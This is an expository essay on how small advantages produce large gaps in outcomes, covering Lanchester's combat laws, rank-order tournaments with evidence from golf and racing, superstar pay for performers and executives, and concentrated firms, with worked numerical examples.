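Suppose that two fleets, Red and Blue, each have 10 ships, that each ship fires 10 missiles and can intercept 10, and that one hit disables a ship. Both fleets fire 100 missiles and intercept all 100, so neither loses a ship. If Red has an eleventh ship, it fires 110 missiles, Blue intercepts 100, and the remaining 10 can disable all 10 Blue ships. Red can intercept 110 missiles, so Blue's 100 do no damage. A 10 per cent lead in ships has changed the result of a single exchange from no losses to the loss of one entire fleet. Under the square law, Red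 would have lost more than half its ships in defeating Blue.

The outcome is this sensitive because damage depends only on the difference between attack and defence, which are both large and nearly equal. A small advantage in quality has the same effect here as a small advantage in numbers. If both fleets have 10 ships but each Blue ship can intercept only 9 missiles, 10 missiles get through and Blue again loses everything. If every ship on both sides can intercept only 9, the fleets destroy each other.

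Tougher ships slow the collapse but don't prevent it. If it takes five hits to disable a ship, the 11-ship fleet disables two of Blue's ten ships in the first exchange. It disables six more in the second, because the remaining eight can intercept only 80 missiles, and the last two in the third. Blue has two chances to withdraw, compared with none when one hit was enough.

The all-or-nothing result also depends on every missile and interceptor working as planned. A later version of the model treats firepower, interception and damage as random. In that version, a fleet that can intercept exactly as many missiles as it expects to face sometimes loses ships, and an eleventh ship on the other side makes heavy losses more likely but not certain. Researchers have applied versions of Hughes's model to the carrier battle of the Coral Sea in 1942 and to Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in 2012.

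### How well the laws fit real fights

Lanchester's laws are hard to test against real battles because historians seldom know how many soldiers were fighting at each moment. Researchers do have daily figures for the tank battle of Kursk in 1943 and the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted a general form of Lanchester's equations to both. In this form, each side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power p and on its own numbers raised to a power q. Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives the square law, and setting p = q = 1 gives the linear law. If p = 0 and q = 1, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

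None of these three special cases fitted the daily losses well, and quite different pairs of powers fitted about equally well, so the data could not show how much troop numbers mattered. This is weak evidence against the square law in a small firefight, because an army's total strength on a given day is a poor guide to how many of its soldiers were within range of the enemy.

Robert Helmbold, an American military analyst, compared the two sides' starting and final strengths in many battles since 1600. From these he calculated an index of the defender's advantage, approximately the square root of the ratio of the attacker's fractional losses to the defender's. If 12,000 attackers lose 525 soldiers and 15,000 defenders lose 360, the fractions are 4.4 and 2.4 per cent and the index is 1.35. The defender's chance of winning rises with this index along a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas the ratio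 of the two forces' sizes predicts the winner poorly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the force ratio, though, because a commander knows the ratio before the battle, while Helmbold's index is calculated from the losses and so partly describes the result it is supposed to explain. There is probably also a selection effect. Badly outnumbered commanders tend to avoid battle unless terrain, surprise or better troops make up for it, so numbers would look less important than they were in the battles that took place. Even so, the finding is a reason not to predict victory from troop numbers alone.

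For aircraft, the evidence contradicts the square law more directly. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow a square law at the tactical level. They found an asymmetry between attack and defence, which they argue air power theory has obscured by stressing the offensive and the concentration of force. This undermines the calculation for the Me 262. If fighting strength grew only linearly with numbers, the Americans would have needed nine Mustangs for every jet, and the 300 jets would beat the 950 drones with about 194 jets left.

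Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, arguing that modern battles mix aimed fire with conditions that favour the linear law. This keeps αA^1.5 − βB^1.5 constant. In the example of 110 soldiers against 100, the larger side ends with about 29, compared with 10 under the linear law and 46 under the square law. A ninefold edge in quality offsets a 4.3-to-1 disadvantage in numbers, so the drone swarm would need about 1,300 aircraft to match the jets. The exponent is a rule of thumb, and the results for Kursk and the Ardennes give little reason to trust any single value.

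Biologists can control the size of each side in a fight, unlike generals. In 2005 Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams staged fights between groups of fire ants in different numerical ratios and counted the dead. The losses did not fit the square law, and a group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size. Lanchester would perhaps have expected this, because fire ants fight at close quarters.

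In 2023 Samuel Lymbery and colleagues tested how the battlefield affects combat. They put a fixed number of Australian meat ants, which are large and strong, against growing numbers of the smaller Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in a complex arena than in a simple, open one. Simulated battles in the strategy game Age of Empires II had produced the same pattern. This agrees with Lanchester's theory, because many weak fighters can surround a strong one in the open, but obstacles prevent this.

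A 2002 analysis of chimpanzees by Michael Wilson and colleagues also supported the square law, but it tested when the animals choose to fight, not the losses they suffer. The researchers had played recordings of a strange male to wild groups and watched whether they approached. A model that assumed losses follow the square law predicted the chimpanzees' willingness to approach. It also implied that they should enter a fight between groups only when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1.

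### Where the square law fails

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers only if all its soldiers can fight at once. Suppose the 110 soldiers meet the 100 in a mountain pass with room for 50 on each side, and reserves step forward to replace the fallen. The larger force ends with about 32 soldiers instead of the square law's 46. If the pass has room for only ten on each side, it ends with 15, close to the linear law's 10.

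Modern weapons create a similar limit in the open. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine*, the military historian Trevor Dupuy observed that deadlier weapons forced formations to spread out, and he proposed a mathematical relationship between lethality and dispersion. Soldiers spread over several kilometres cannot all shoot at the same enemy unless their weapons have enough range. The magazine expects long-range robotic weapons to make this possible.

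In Seymour Deitchman's 1962 model of guerrilla warfare, guerrillas in ambush can aim at regular troops in the open, while the regulars can only fire blindly into the area where the guerrillas are hiding. The regulars' strength then depends on the square of their numbers, while the guerrillas' strength depends on their numbers alone. Suppose that against 100 guerrillas, a regular soldier's blind fire is at first as effective as a guerrilla's aimed fire. The regulars still need about 141 soldiers to fight to a draw, because the guerrillas become harder to hit as their numbers fall. Against ten guerrillas in the same area, they need about 45. With only 10 per cent more fighters than the guerrillas, the regulars would lose in either case.

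Cover reduces the effect of the enemy's fire without hiding the target completely. According to the Dupuy Institute, soldiers who decide they cannot advance often stop and seek cover, and a weaker force can successfully fight a stronger one by defending. In the equations, cover that stops three out of four hits makes up for being outnumbered two to one. Decoys can do the same. If only one target in four is real and the enemy cannot tell which, three-quarters of the enemy's fire is wasted.

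The square law also assumes that losses build up gradually, so both sides keep shooting as they shrink. If every shot kills at once, the outcome depends on who shoots first. For example, if the 100 soldiers fire first and each hits a different one of the 110, ten are left to fire back, and they hit ten. The next volley kills the ten survivors, and the smaller side wins with 90 soldiers left. The law also fails for machine guns, unguided artillery and nuclear weapons, because one weapon can kill many people at a time.

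Finally, the large gaps in the table require a fight to the finish, and armies in recorded battles have normally stopped fighting after losing a small fraction of their strength. If the side with 100 soldiers withdraws after losing 20, the larger side has lost about 18, and the ratio between them has risen only from 1.10 to 1.15. When the forces are close, the smaller side has time to withdraw. If each soldier puts one enemy out of action every ten hours on average, the smaller side loses its first 20 soldiers in about two hours and the rest in another thirteen. Against 200 soldiers, it would lose all 100 in about five and a half hours.

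## Prizes awarded by rank

In a contest with prizes for finishing place, the organiser sets the gap between winner and loser in advance, whereas in a battle the gap depends on how long the two sides fight. Companies run such a contest when several vice-presidents compete to become president. The winner's salary may triple on the day of the promotion, although the winner is no more skilled than the day before. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained such jumps in pay as prizes. They argued that a president's salary need not match what the president produces, because a high salary can pay for itself by making all the junior managers work harder for the chance to earn it.

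### Effort, luck and the prize spread

In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers, A and B, compete, and each one's output q is the sum of effort and luck:

q = μ + ε

Here μ is the worker's effort and ε is a random amount that averages zero. The worker with the larger output gets the prize W₁ and the other gets W₂, whatever the margin. Effort costs the worker C(μ), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.

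Worker A wins if A's lead in effort is larger than B's lead in luck. Let G(x) be the probability that B's lead in luck is smaller than x. Then A's expected income, after subtracting the cost of effort, is

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × G(μ_A − μ_B) − C(μ_A)

A should raise effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. An extra unit raises the chance of winning by g(μ_A − μ_B), where g is the slope of G, so the best choice satisfies

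(W₁ − W₂) × g(μ_A − μ_B) = C′(μ_A)

C′ is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort. B faces the same problem, and two equal workers choose the same effort, which leaves

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ)

The difference W₁ − W₂ is the prize spread. The prizes affect effort only through their spread, so prizes of 30 and 20 have the same effect as prizes of 10 and 0. The level of the prizes affects whether people enter. The term g(0) is the density of luck at a tie, which measures how often luck leaves the two so close that a little more effort decides the result.

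Suppose the spread is 10, effort μ costs μ²/2 (so its marginal cost is μ), and luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ, and the formula gives an effort of 2.82/σ.

| Standard deviation of luck | Effort from the formula | Cost of that effort | Chance of winning with a lead of 1 in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 64% |
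| 0.5 | 5.64 | 15.9 | 92% |

The last row cannot be an equilibrium because each worker would spend 15.9 for an even chance of gaining 10, and would do better to make no effort. In this example, no pair of efforts is stable once the standard deviation falls below about 0.9, just as none is stable in Tullock's contest when decisiveness is above 2. Lazear and Rosen conclude that such contests work only if chance plays a significant part. Without luck, the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

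The gap between first and second depends only on the prizes. Two equal workers who make the same effort still end up with prizes 10 apart. When there is less luck, the gap stays at 10, but both workers try harder and a better worker wins more reliably.

An employer who cannot measure performance well needs a larger spread to get the same effort. If a unit of output is worth 1 to the firm, the efficient effort in the example is also 1. Getting that effort takes a spread of 7.1 when the standard deviation of luck is 2, and 14.2 when it is 4. A large jump in pay at promotion may therefore mean that promotion depends partly on luck, and it is weak evidence of how much better the winner is.

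Lazear and Rosen also showed that, if workers don't mind risk, a well-chosen spread produces the same effort as paying for each unit of output. Rank is often easier to observe than output. A board may be able to tell which of two vice-presidents is better without knowing how much profit either adds. Comparing them also removes the effect of any luck they share, such as a bad year for the whole firm.

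### Prize money and golf scores

Professional golf is a good test of the model because every player has a score and the PGA Tour, the main American men's circuit, divides every purse in the same proportions. Frick and Simmons (2007), in *The allocation of rewards in athletic contests*, give the shares as 18 per cent for the winner, 10.8 for the runner-up and 6.8 for third place. The gaps between prizes therefore grow in proportion to the purse.

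*Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) compared scores in 39 golf tournaments of the 1984 season, with purses between $200,000 and $800,000. After adjusting for course difficulty, weather, the player's usual scoring and the quality of the field, it found that scores over the four rounds were 1.1 strokes lower for an extra $100,000 in the purse. The extra money raised the difference between first and second prize by only $7,200.

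In the 1988 working paper that preceded the article, Ehrenberg and Bognanno argued that money can affect even professionals who presumably always try to win, because concentration is hard to keep up over four days of play and a season of travel. The scores support this explanation. The purse made almost no difference in the first two rounds, but in the last round, players who stood to gain unusually much from moving up a place scored between 1.0 and 1.7 strokes lower by most of the paper's measures. The last-round effect appeared only among golfers whose recent wins guaranteed them entry to any tournament. The others also had to earn enough over the season to qualify for the next one, so the purse was a poorer measure of what they had at stake.

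The evidence for the 1.1-stroke estimate is weaker than the number of golfers suggests, because the purse varies only between tournaments. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno treated each tournament as one observation, the estimate stayed the same but was only about 1.9 times its standard error, slightly below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Their study of the 1987 European tour also linked larger prizes to better play. But according to Lynch's *The effort effects of prizes in the second half of tournaments* (2005), Jonathan Orszag applied the same model to different golf data in 1994 and found no relationship.

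Large prizes may also attract better competitors without making anyone try harder. Lynch and a co-author had found this in road running, where races with more prize money were faster because faster runners entered them. To separate effort from selection, Lynch studied incentives within races, using Arabian horse races in the United States and Canada from 1991 to 1995. He measured how much money each horse would lose by falling back two lengths at the half-mile mark. In the 10,657 rides over six furlongs, an extra $1,000 at risk was associated with a finishing time only about 0.02 seconds faster, in a race that took 84 seconds on average. The effect agrees with the theory but is tiny, although a horse probably responds much less to its rider's incentives than a golfer does to his own.

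### When rivals are unequal

If one competitor is clearly better, extra effort seldom changes the result. Suppose that A produces more than B from the same effort, by a fixed amount. In the equation for the best choice of effort, g now takes its value at the size of A's advantage, which is lower than at a tie. The bell curve is symmetric, so this applies to both workers, and they reduce their effort equally. With the same spread of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the results are:

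| A's advantage in output | Effort of each worker | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |

Economists call this fall in effort the discouragement effect. Small leads reduce effort only slightly, because the bell curve is nearly flat at the top. An advantage of 1 lowers effort by 6 per cent, and an advantage of 4 by 63 per cent.

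People do not always behave this way. Ehrenberg and Bognanno describe an experiment with 225 paid students in which the disadvantaged players tried harder than the theory predicted. A weaker competitor can also gamble, since losing by more does not reduce a rank prize. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 for both workers and B's output is on average 1 lower. B wins about 8 per cent of the time. If B switches to a risky method that raises the standard deviation of B's luck to 2, B's chance rises to 31 per cent, even though B's average output is no better. Frick and Simmons therefore expect leaders to play safe and those behind to take risks.

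Organisers can also make contests more even. In some horse races, officials put lead weights in the saddles of the faster horses. Lazear and Rosen calculated that a competitive labour market would settle on a handicap that cancels only half the difference between two workers, because the better one contributes more to the total output.

### Golf against Tiger Woods

A dominant player also leaves everyone else competing for lower prizes. If one golfer is almost certain to win, the next best are competing for second place instead of first. The gap between first and second prize is 7.2 per cent of the purse, and the gap between second and third is 4.0 per cent. In a $5 million tournament, the difference at stake therefore falls from $360,000 to $200,000.

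Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, looked for this effect by comparing tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated men's golf in the early 2000s. When he played, other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 worse over the whole tournament. The highest-ranked players, who had the most to lose from his presence, did about 1.4 strokes worse over the tournament. Brown estimated that Woods would have earned $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million between 1999 and 2006, about 11 per cent less, if his rivals had played as usual (*Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition*, 2011).

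Brown found no sign that the others were taking more risks. She told Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that the effect vanished when Woods was in a slump. He was still famous and still drew crowds then, which supports the idea that players were reacting to their chances of winning. Intimidation is another possible explanation. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) found that golfers paired with him between 1998 and 2001 scored 0.462 strokes a round worse than normal, and that his effect on the rest of the field was small at most. A 2009 study by Jonathan Guryan and colleagues, which used the tour's partly random pairings, found no such effect on his playing partners.

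Comparing tournaments with and without Woods is difficult because he chose which ones to enter. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) reports that the top-ranked players scored six strokes worse when he played. Most of that difference disappears after comparing each golfer with his own record on the same course and adjusting for the weather and the total prize money.

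Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman objected in 2014 that Brown's result depended on which tournaments she included and how she calculated the uncertainty. All the golfers in a tournament face the same wind and hole positions, so one hard day produces many bad scores at once. A calculation that ignores this makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Babington and colleagues repeated the analysis with 272 tournaments and allowed for these shared conditions. In the first round, top players still did about 0.7 strokes worse against Woods, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Over the whole tournament, the estimate was 1.1 strokes worse, with a margin of error of about 2 strokes in either direction. That range includes both zero and Brown's 1.4 strokes, so the data neither confirm nor rule out the effect.

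They then looked for the effect in women's golf and skiing. Annika Sörenstam dominated women's golf at least as much as Woods dominated men's, but when she played, the top players did 0.1 strokes worse in the first round and 0.6 strokes better over the whole tournament, neither of which was statistically different from zero. The ski champions Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn had no reliable effect on the times of other leading skiers. The lowest-ranked men were 8 percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part. The paper's proposed explanation is that weaker athletes may learn from a star or rise to the occasion.

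### One prize or several

A second prize gives weaker competitors something to aim for. Stefan Szymanski and Tommaso Valletti, whose model Babington and colleagues describe, point out that neither of them would run hard against the sprinter Usain Bolt for a single prize, but that a second prize would make them race each other. In their model of one strong and two weak contestants, the weak ones compete only for second place as the strong one becomes unbeatable. If the chance of winning is proportional to effort, each weak contestant then puts in effort worth a quarter of the second prize. With a total purse of 100, the weak contestants make no effort if the winner takes everything, but each puts in effort worth 10 if the purse is split 60 to 40.

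The second prize also has a drawback, because the best contestants can relax and still collect something. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela, in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), worked out when the benefit outweighs it. In their model there is no luck, each contestant knows only their own ability, and the organiser has a fixed purse and wants to maximise total effort. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, the organiser should give the whole purse to the winner. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes can be better. The ablest contestants are then already working so hard that a slightly smaller first prize reduces their effort only a little, while a second prize can strongly motivate those in the middle.

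In 1902, Francis Galton proposed that a fair way to divide prize money between first and second place was in proportion to their expected leads over third. If speeds in the field follow a bell curve, the winner should get about three times as much as the runner-up, because on average first place beats second by twice the margin by which second beats third. Actual prizes are closer together, with the winner getting about twice the runner-up's prize in the big marathons and tennis tournaments and 1.7 times in American golf.

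### Too many entrants

Large prizes also affect how many people compete. In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued that contests with a few big winners draw in too many people. Each entrant thinks about their own chance of winning and ignores how entering lowers everyone else's. Many also overrate themselves. In an experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999), people entered a market more often when their pay depended on their own skill than when it depended on chance.

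Suppose that a singer's talent is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that nobody knows their own until they have given up a job paying $50,000. Listeners value the best singer's work at $1 million times that singer's talent, the best singer collects all of it, and the others earn nothing. Among N singers, the best has an average talent of N/(N + 1), so each can expect to earn

$1,000,000 / (N + 1)

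People keep entering until each singer's expected earnings fall to $50,000, which happens at 19 singers. Together they earn $950,000, the same as they would have earned in their old jobs. If only four had entered, the best would have earned $800,000 on average and the other 15 would have earned $750,000 elsewhere, a total of $1.55 million. The 15 extra singers raise the winner's average talent from 0.80 to 0.95, at a cost of $750,000 in lost work.

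Frank and Cook favoured more progressive taxes, partly because smaller prizes would attract fewer contestants. In the example, a 75 per cent tax on the winner's prize would cut the number of contestants to four. But such a tax would also shrink the gap between prizes, and in Lazear and Rosen's example, a gap a quarter as large leads to a quarter of the effort.

The argument also depends on how much of the value goes to the winner. If the best singer collects only a quarter of what the work is worth to listeners, four people enter without any tax, which is the best number. If the singer collects a tenth, only one person enters, which is too few. Whether a contest attracts too many people is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between singers and firms competing for the same patent.

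Organisers often limit entry because a larger field lowers each contestant's chance of winning, and so the incentive to try. Most PGA tournaments admit 144 or 156 golfers, and the largest tennis tournaments start with 128 players. People can also find out how good they are before they give up much else. In 2007 the lowest level of men's professional tennis had nearly 4,200 tournaments with purses of $10,000 to $15,000. A player who keeps losing there learns that a tennis career is unlikely, although some may go on trying for years.

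## Superstar markets

A golf tour decides in advance how much more the winner gets than the runner-up, but the incomes of singers, novelists and software companies depend on how many people buy from them and at what price. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* how small differences in talent can still lead to enormous differences in income in such markets.

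His theory requires that one performer can serve many buyers at little extra cost, as a singer can with a recording but not in a small hall. It also requires that buyers not accept quantity in place of quality, since several mediocre singers do not add up to one excellent performance. Better performers then sell to more people and charge each more, so earnings rise faster than talent.

Rosen borrowed an example from the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall. The soprano Elizabeth Billington reportedly earned £10,000 in one season at the start of the nineteenth century. Marshall thought later singers were unlikely to earn much more as long as a human voice could reach only a limited number of people, a limit that recording and broadcasting later removed.

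### Ten seats or a thousand recordings

Suppose 1,000 listeners each want one performance. A performance by any of the many ordinary singers is worth $100 to each listener, and a performance by the one singer who is 5 per cent better is worth $105. Each singer could earn $500 in another job.

If a singer can perform for only ten listeners, an ordinary singer needs $50 a seat to match the $500 the other job pays, and competition keeps the price there. The best singer can charge $55, so she earns $550 and serves 1 per cent of the audience.

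Now suppose the singers all make recordings, and each copy costs $1 to make. Competition pushes the price of an ordinary recording down to $1. The best singer can charge just under $6 and still sell to everybody, because hers is worth $5 more to each listener. She makes nearly $5,000 after paying for the copies, and the others make nothing. With a million listeners she would make nearly $5 million, but singing live to ten seats would still earn her $550.

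Cheap copies produce this income only if listeners cannot make up for lower quality by consuming more. If they could, as people do when they use 5 per cent more of a weaker detergent, $1.05 worth of ordinary recordings would replace one copy of the best, and the best performer could charge no more than that.

| Case | Best singer's customers | Best singer's income | Each ordinary performer's income |
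|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seats each | 10 | $550 | $500 |
| Recordings, quantity cannot replace quality | 1,000 | about $5,000 | $0 |
| Recordings, quantity can replace quality | 1,000 | about $50 | $0 |

In the last two cases the best singer takes the whole market, but she earns a hundred times more when a larger quantity of music cannot make up for lower quality. Her premium is then 5 per cent of what the music is worth to a listener. If quantity can make up for quality, her premium is only 5 per cent of the cost of a copy.

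The example also assumes that all listeners agree about who is better. Suppose instead that two recordings sell at the same price and each listener personally favours one singer or the other by an amount spread evenly between $0 and $10. The singer with the 5 per cent edge then gets 75 per cent of the listeners, or 55 per cent if the amounts range up to $50. Differences in taste therefore protect weaker sellers, even when copies are free.

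Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that superstar effects also appear in markets without Rosen's conditions, and that small quality differences may not produce large differences in earnings. In the example, the ordinary assumption that tastes vary removes most of the effect.

### Chief executives

One decision by a chief executive can affect an entire company, even though a day of the executive's work can't be copied cheaply. A company cannot replace an excellent chief executive with three average ones. In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) calls this indivisibility: an employer has to assign one person to the job, so pay need not be proportional to skill.

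In 2008 Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, turned this idea into a model that they could fit to data. They rank companies by size and executives by talent. An executive with talent T raises the value of a company of size S by

C × S × T

where C is a constant. The same talent is worth more in a larger company, so the largest company outbids the others for the best executive, the second largest gets the second best, and so on. In equilibrium, pay changes from one rank n to the next according to

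w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

Here w′ is the change in pay and T′ is the change in talent. With each step up the ranking, pay rises by what the extra talent is worth to the company at that rank.

Two further assumptions give the pay at every rank. The first is that company sizes follow Zipf's law, so the largest company is 250 times as large as number 250. The second is that differences in talent between neighbouring ranks are proportional to n^(−1/3), where n is the rank. Gabaix and Landier take this form from the statistics of extreme values and fit it to the observed link between pay and company size. Adding up the pay differences between neighbouring ranks makes pay proportional to n^(−1/3) as well, so executive number 1 earns 250^(1/3), or about 6.3, times as much as number 250.

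The talent gap behind this difference is tiny. In 2004 the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million, and company number 250 was worth $25 billion. If that company could have the best executive for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by

0.5 × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × 8.34 million / 25 billion = 0.016%

The difference in talent is worth about $4 million to company number 250, but the best executive would cost about $44 million more, so the company does not make an offer. The same difference is worth about $1 billion to a company 250 times as large, because company size amplifies its value. The exponent is about 11,000 when performance is measured by the value of company number 250 under each executive.

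The sixfold gap in pay depends on Zipf's law holding exactly, even for the largest company. Under the law, that company would have been worth over $6 trillion, far more than any company was at the time. In the same model, pay rises with the cube root of company size, so if the largest company were 27 times the size of number 250, it would pay roughly three times as much.

The argument for a small talent gap requires fewer assumptions. Suppose a $25 billion company declines to hire a better executive who would cost $25 million more. If the board is acting sensibly, that executive would add no more than 0.1 per cent to the company's value.

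### Talent or bargaining power

That argument assumes that boards bargain hard, which critics doubt. In *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (2003), Bebchuk and Fried argue that boards of companies with scattered shareholders do not negotiate at arm's length, and that managers influence their own pay. They repeated the case in *Tackling the Managerial Power Problem* (2018). If they are right, a large pay gap may reflect who controls the board, and the figure of 0.016 per cent is weak evidence, because Gabaix and Landier inferred it from pay instead of measuring what executives achieved.

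Gabaix and Landier reply mainly that pay has followed company size. Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose sixfold after inflation. Gabaix and Landier also found that a large deterioration in shareholder rights, of two standard deviations, went with only 11.4 per cent more pay, although they warn that their measure of these rights is noisy and probably understates the effect.

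The financial crisis provided a further test. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that company value fell by 17 per cent and CEO pay by 28 per cent in 2007–2009. Over the next two years, value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent.

Company size explains executive pay much less well in earlier decades. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, followed top officers of large American companies from 1936 to 2005. Median pay, adjusted for inflation, hardly changed from the late 1940s to the 1970s, even though companies grew. Frydman and Saks think this history is a problem both for explanations based on company size and for those based on managers taking more pay than their work is worth.

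Both sides could be partly right, because overpayment spreads through a competitive market. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay doubles at every company, but if a tenth decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9 per cent. A few weak boards could therefore raise pay even at companies whose boards bargain well.

### Stars without superior talent

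The economist Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that a star need not be better than anyone else. People enjoy music more when they know something about the artist, and they learn partly by talking to other fans. It is easier to find someone to talk to about a popular artist, so new listeners choose artists who are already popular, which is a form of network effect. In his 2005 chapter *Stardom and Talent*, Adler contrasts this with Rosen's view that stars are more talented, but by less than their success suggests.

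In a simple model, luck alone can make one of two equally good singers far more popular than the other. Each starts with one fan, and every new listener adopts the favourite of a randomly chosen existing fan. In the long run, the first singer's share of the audience is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent. One of the two therefore ends up with more than three-quarters of the audience half the time, and with more than 90 per cent one time in five.

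Real markets run only once, so an observer cannot tell whether a hit succeeded through quality or luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same market several times. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from people copying one another.

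In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in no particular order, and in the second they appeared as a list with the most downloaded at the top. Downloads were more unequal when participants saw the counts, and even more unequal when they saw a ranked list. The same song's success also varied more from world to world.

The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads among participants who could not see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Watts wrote in the *New York Times* in 2007 that "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only a 50 per cent chance of finishing among the five most popular.

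A smaller repeat with 2,930 participants of quite different backgrounds and tastes gave similar results. But the downloads were free and took a few minutes of attention. Buyers who spend more or can check quality, such as companies choosing software, may copy one another less. The experiment is strong evidence that copying can create stars, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in markets where mistakes are expensive.

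### Superstar firms

Companies can also be superstars. Autor, Dorn and colleagues used this idea in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (working paper 2017, final version 2020) to explain why workers' share of national income has fallen in the United States and many other countries. They suggest that globalisation or new technology pushes sales towards the most productive firms in each industry, which make high profits and spend a smaller part of their income on wages.

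Workers' share of an industry's income can then fall even if it stays the same inside every firm. Suppose one firm pays out 50 per cent of its income in wages and its rival pays out 70 per cent. If the two firms have equal incomes, workers receive 60 per cent of the industry's income. If the first firm grows to 80 per cent of the industry's income, workers receive 54 per cent.

Autor and colleagues tested the idea on records of individual firms from the US Economic Census since 1982. They found that sales had become more concentrated in a few firms, that workers' share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, and that most of the fall came from sales moving between firms. They found similar patterns in other countries. A shorter article, *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* (2017), describes the competition as "winner take most".

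Later research has confirmed parts of this account. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found in 2024 that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by the 2010s. Concentration was therefore rising long before the internet, so digital technology can explain at most part of the increase.

In a 2021 study of American manufacturing plants, Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that workers' share in the sector fell from 61 per cent in 1967 to 41 per cent in 2012, while it rose slightly at the typical plant. This agrees with the finding that production moved between producers. But the plants responsible had only a temporary advantage. Their wage share fell as they grew and recovered after five to eight years, so they were not established superstars that outgrew the rest.

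Measured concentration also depends on whether the market is defined nationally or locally. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported in 2021 that concentration had risen nationally but fallen locally in many industries. When a national chain opens a branch in a new town, it gains national share and also gives local shoppers another option. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon disputed the idea that leading firms have pulled ahead, finding in 2019 that the contribution of star firms to American productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since 2000. Sales have clearly become more concentrated nationally, but it is uncertain whether a growing productivity lead is the cause.

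### Measuring cheap reproduction and poor substitution

One can measure how cheaply a seller can reproduce its product by comparing the average cost of a unit with the cost of making one more. A recording that costs $100,000 to make and $1 to copy has an average cost of $101 with 1,000 buyers and $1.10 with a million, so the larger seller can charge far less. The number of customers a seller can serve before costs rise or quality drops also matters. A surgeon reaches that limit after a few operations a day. An AI model uses computing power for every answer, so each additional answer costs money.

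Prices show whether quantity can replace quality. If a product that is 5 per cent better costs about 5 per cent more, buyers probably treat it as slightly more of the same thing, but not if it costs several times as much. A direct test is to offer people a choice between one excellent item and several ordinary ones for the same total price.

Buyers' willingness to switch between sellers is a separate matter, and economists measure it by the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage change in the relative quantities people buy when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. In a standard model of demand, two sellers that charge the same price have sales in the ratio

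sales ratio = (quality ratio)^(σ − 1)

so σ − 1 is the amplification. A seller with a 5 per cent edge in quality sells 10 per cent more than its rival if σ is 3, 63 per cent more if σ is 11, and over 11 times as much if σ is 51. A small lead therefore pays best when buyers switch easily between sellers but will not accept two poor products in place of one good one.

Measuring quality is the hardest part. In 1991, William Hamlen rated the voices of 115 singers who made records in the United States between 1955 and 1987, using the harmonic content of the word "love" as each sang it. Record sales rose with voice quality, but less than in proportion, so the amplification was below 1. That counts against Rosen's theory only if listeners buy records mainly for the voice, and they may care as much about the songs.

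## Network effects and the search market

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone is useless to the only person who has one, and a telephone company's service improves relative to its rivals' as its lead in subscribers grows. A recording sounds the same however many people own it, so a singer who is 5 per cent better than her rival is still 5 per cent better after a million sales. A network effect can therefore enlarge a small lead, and it can also allow the worse product to win the market.

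### How users make a product better

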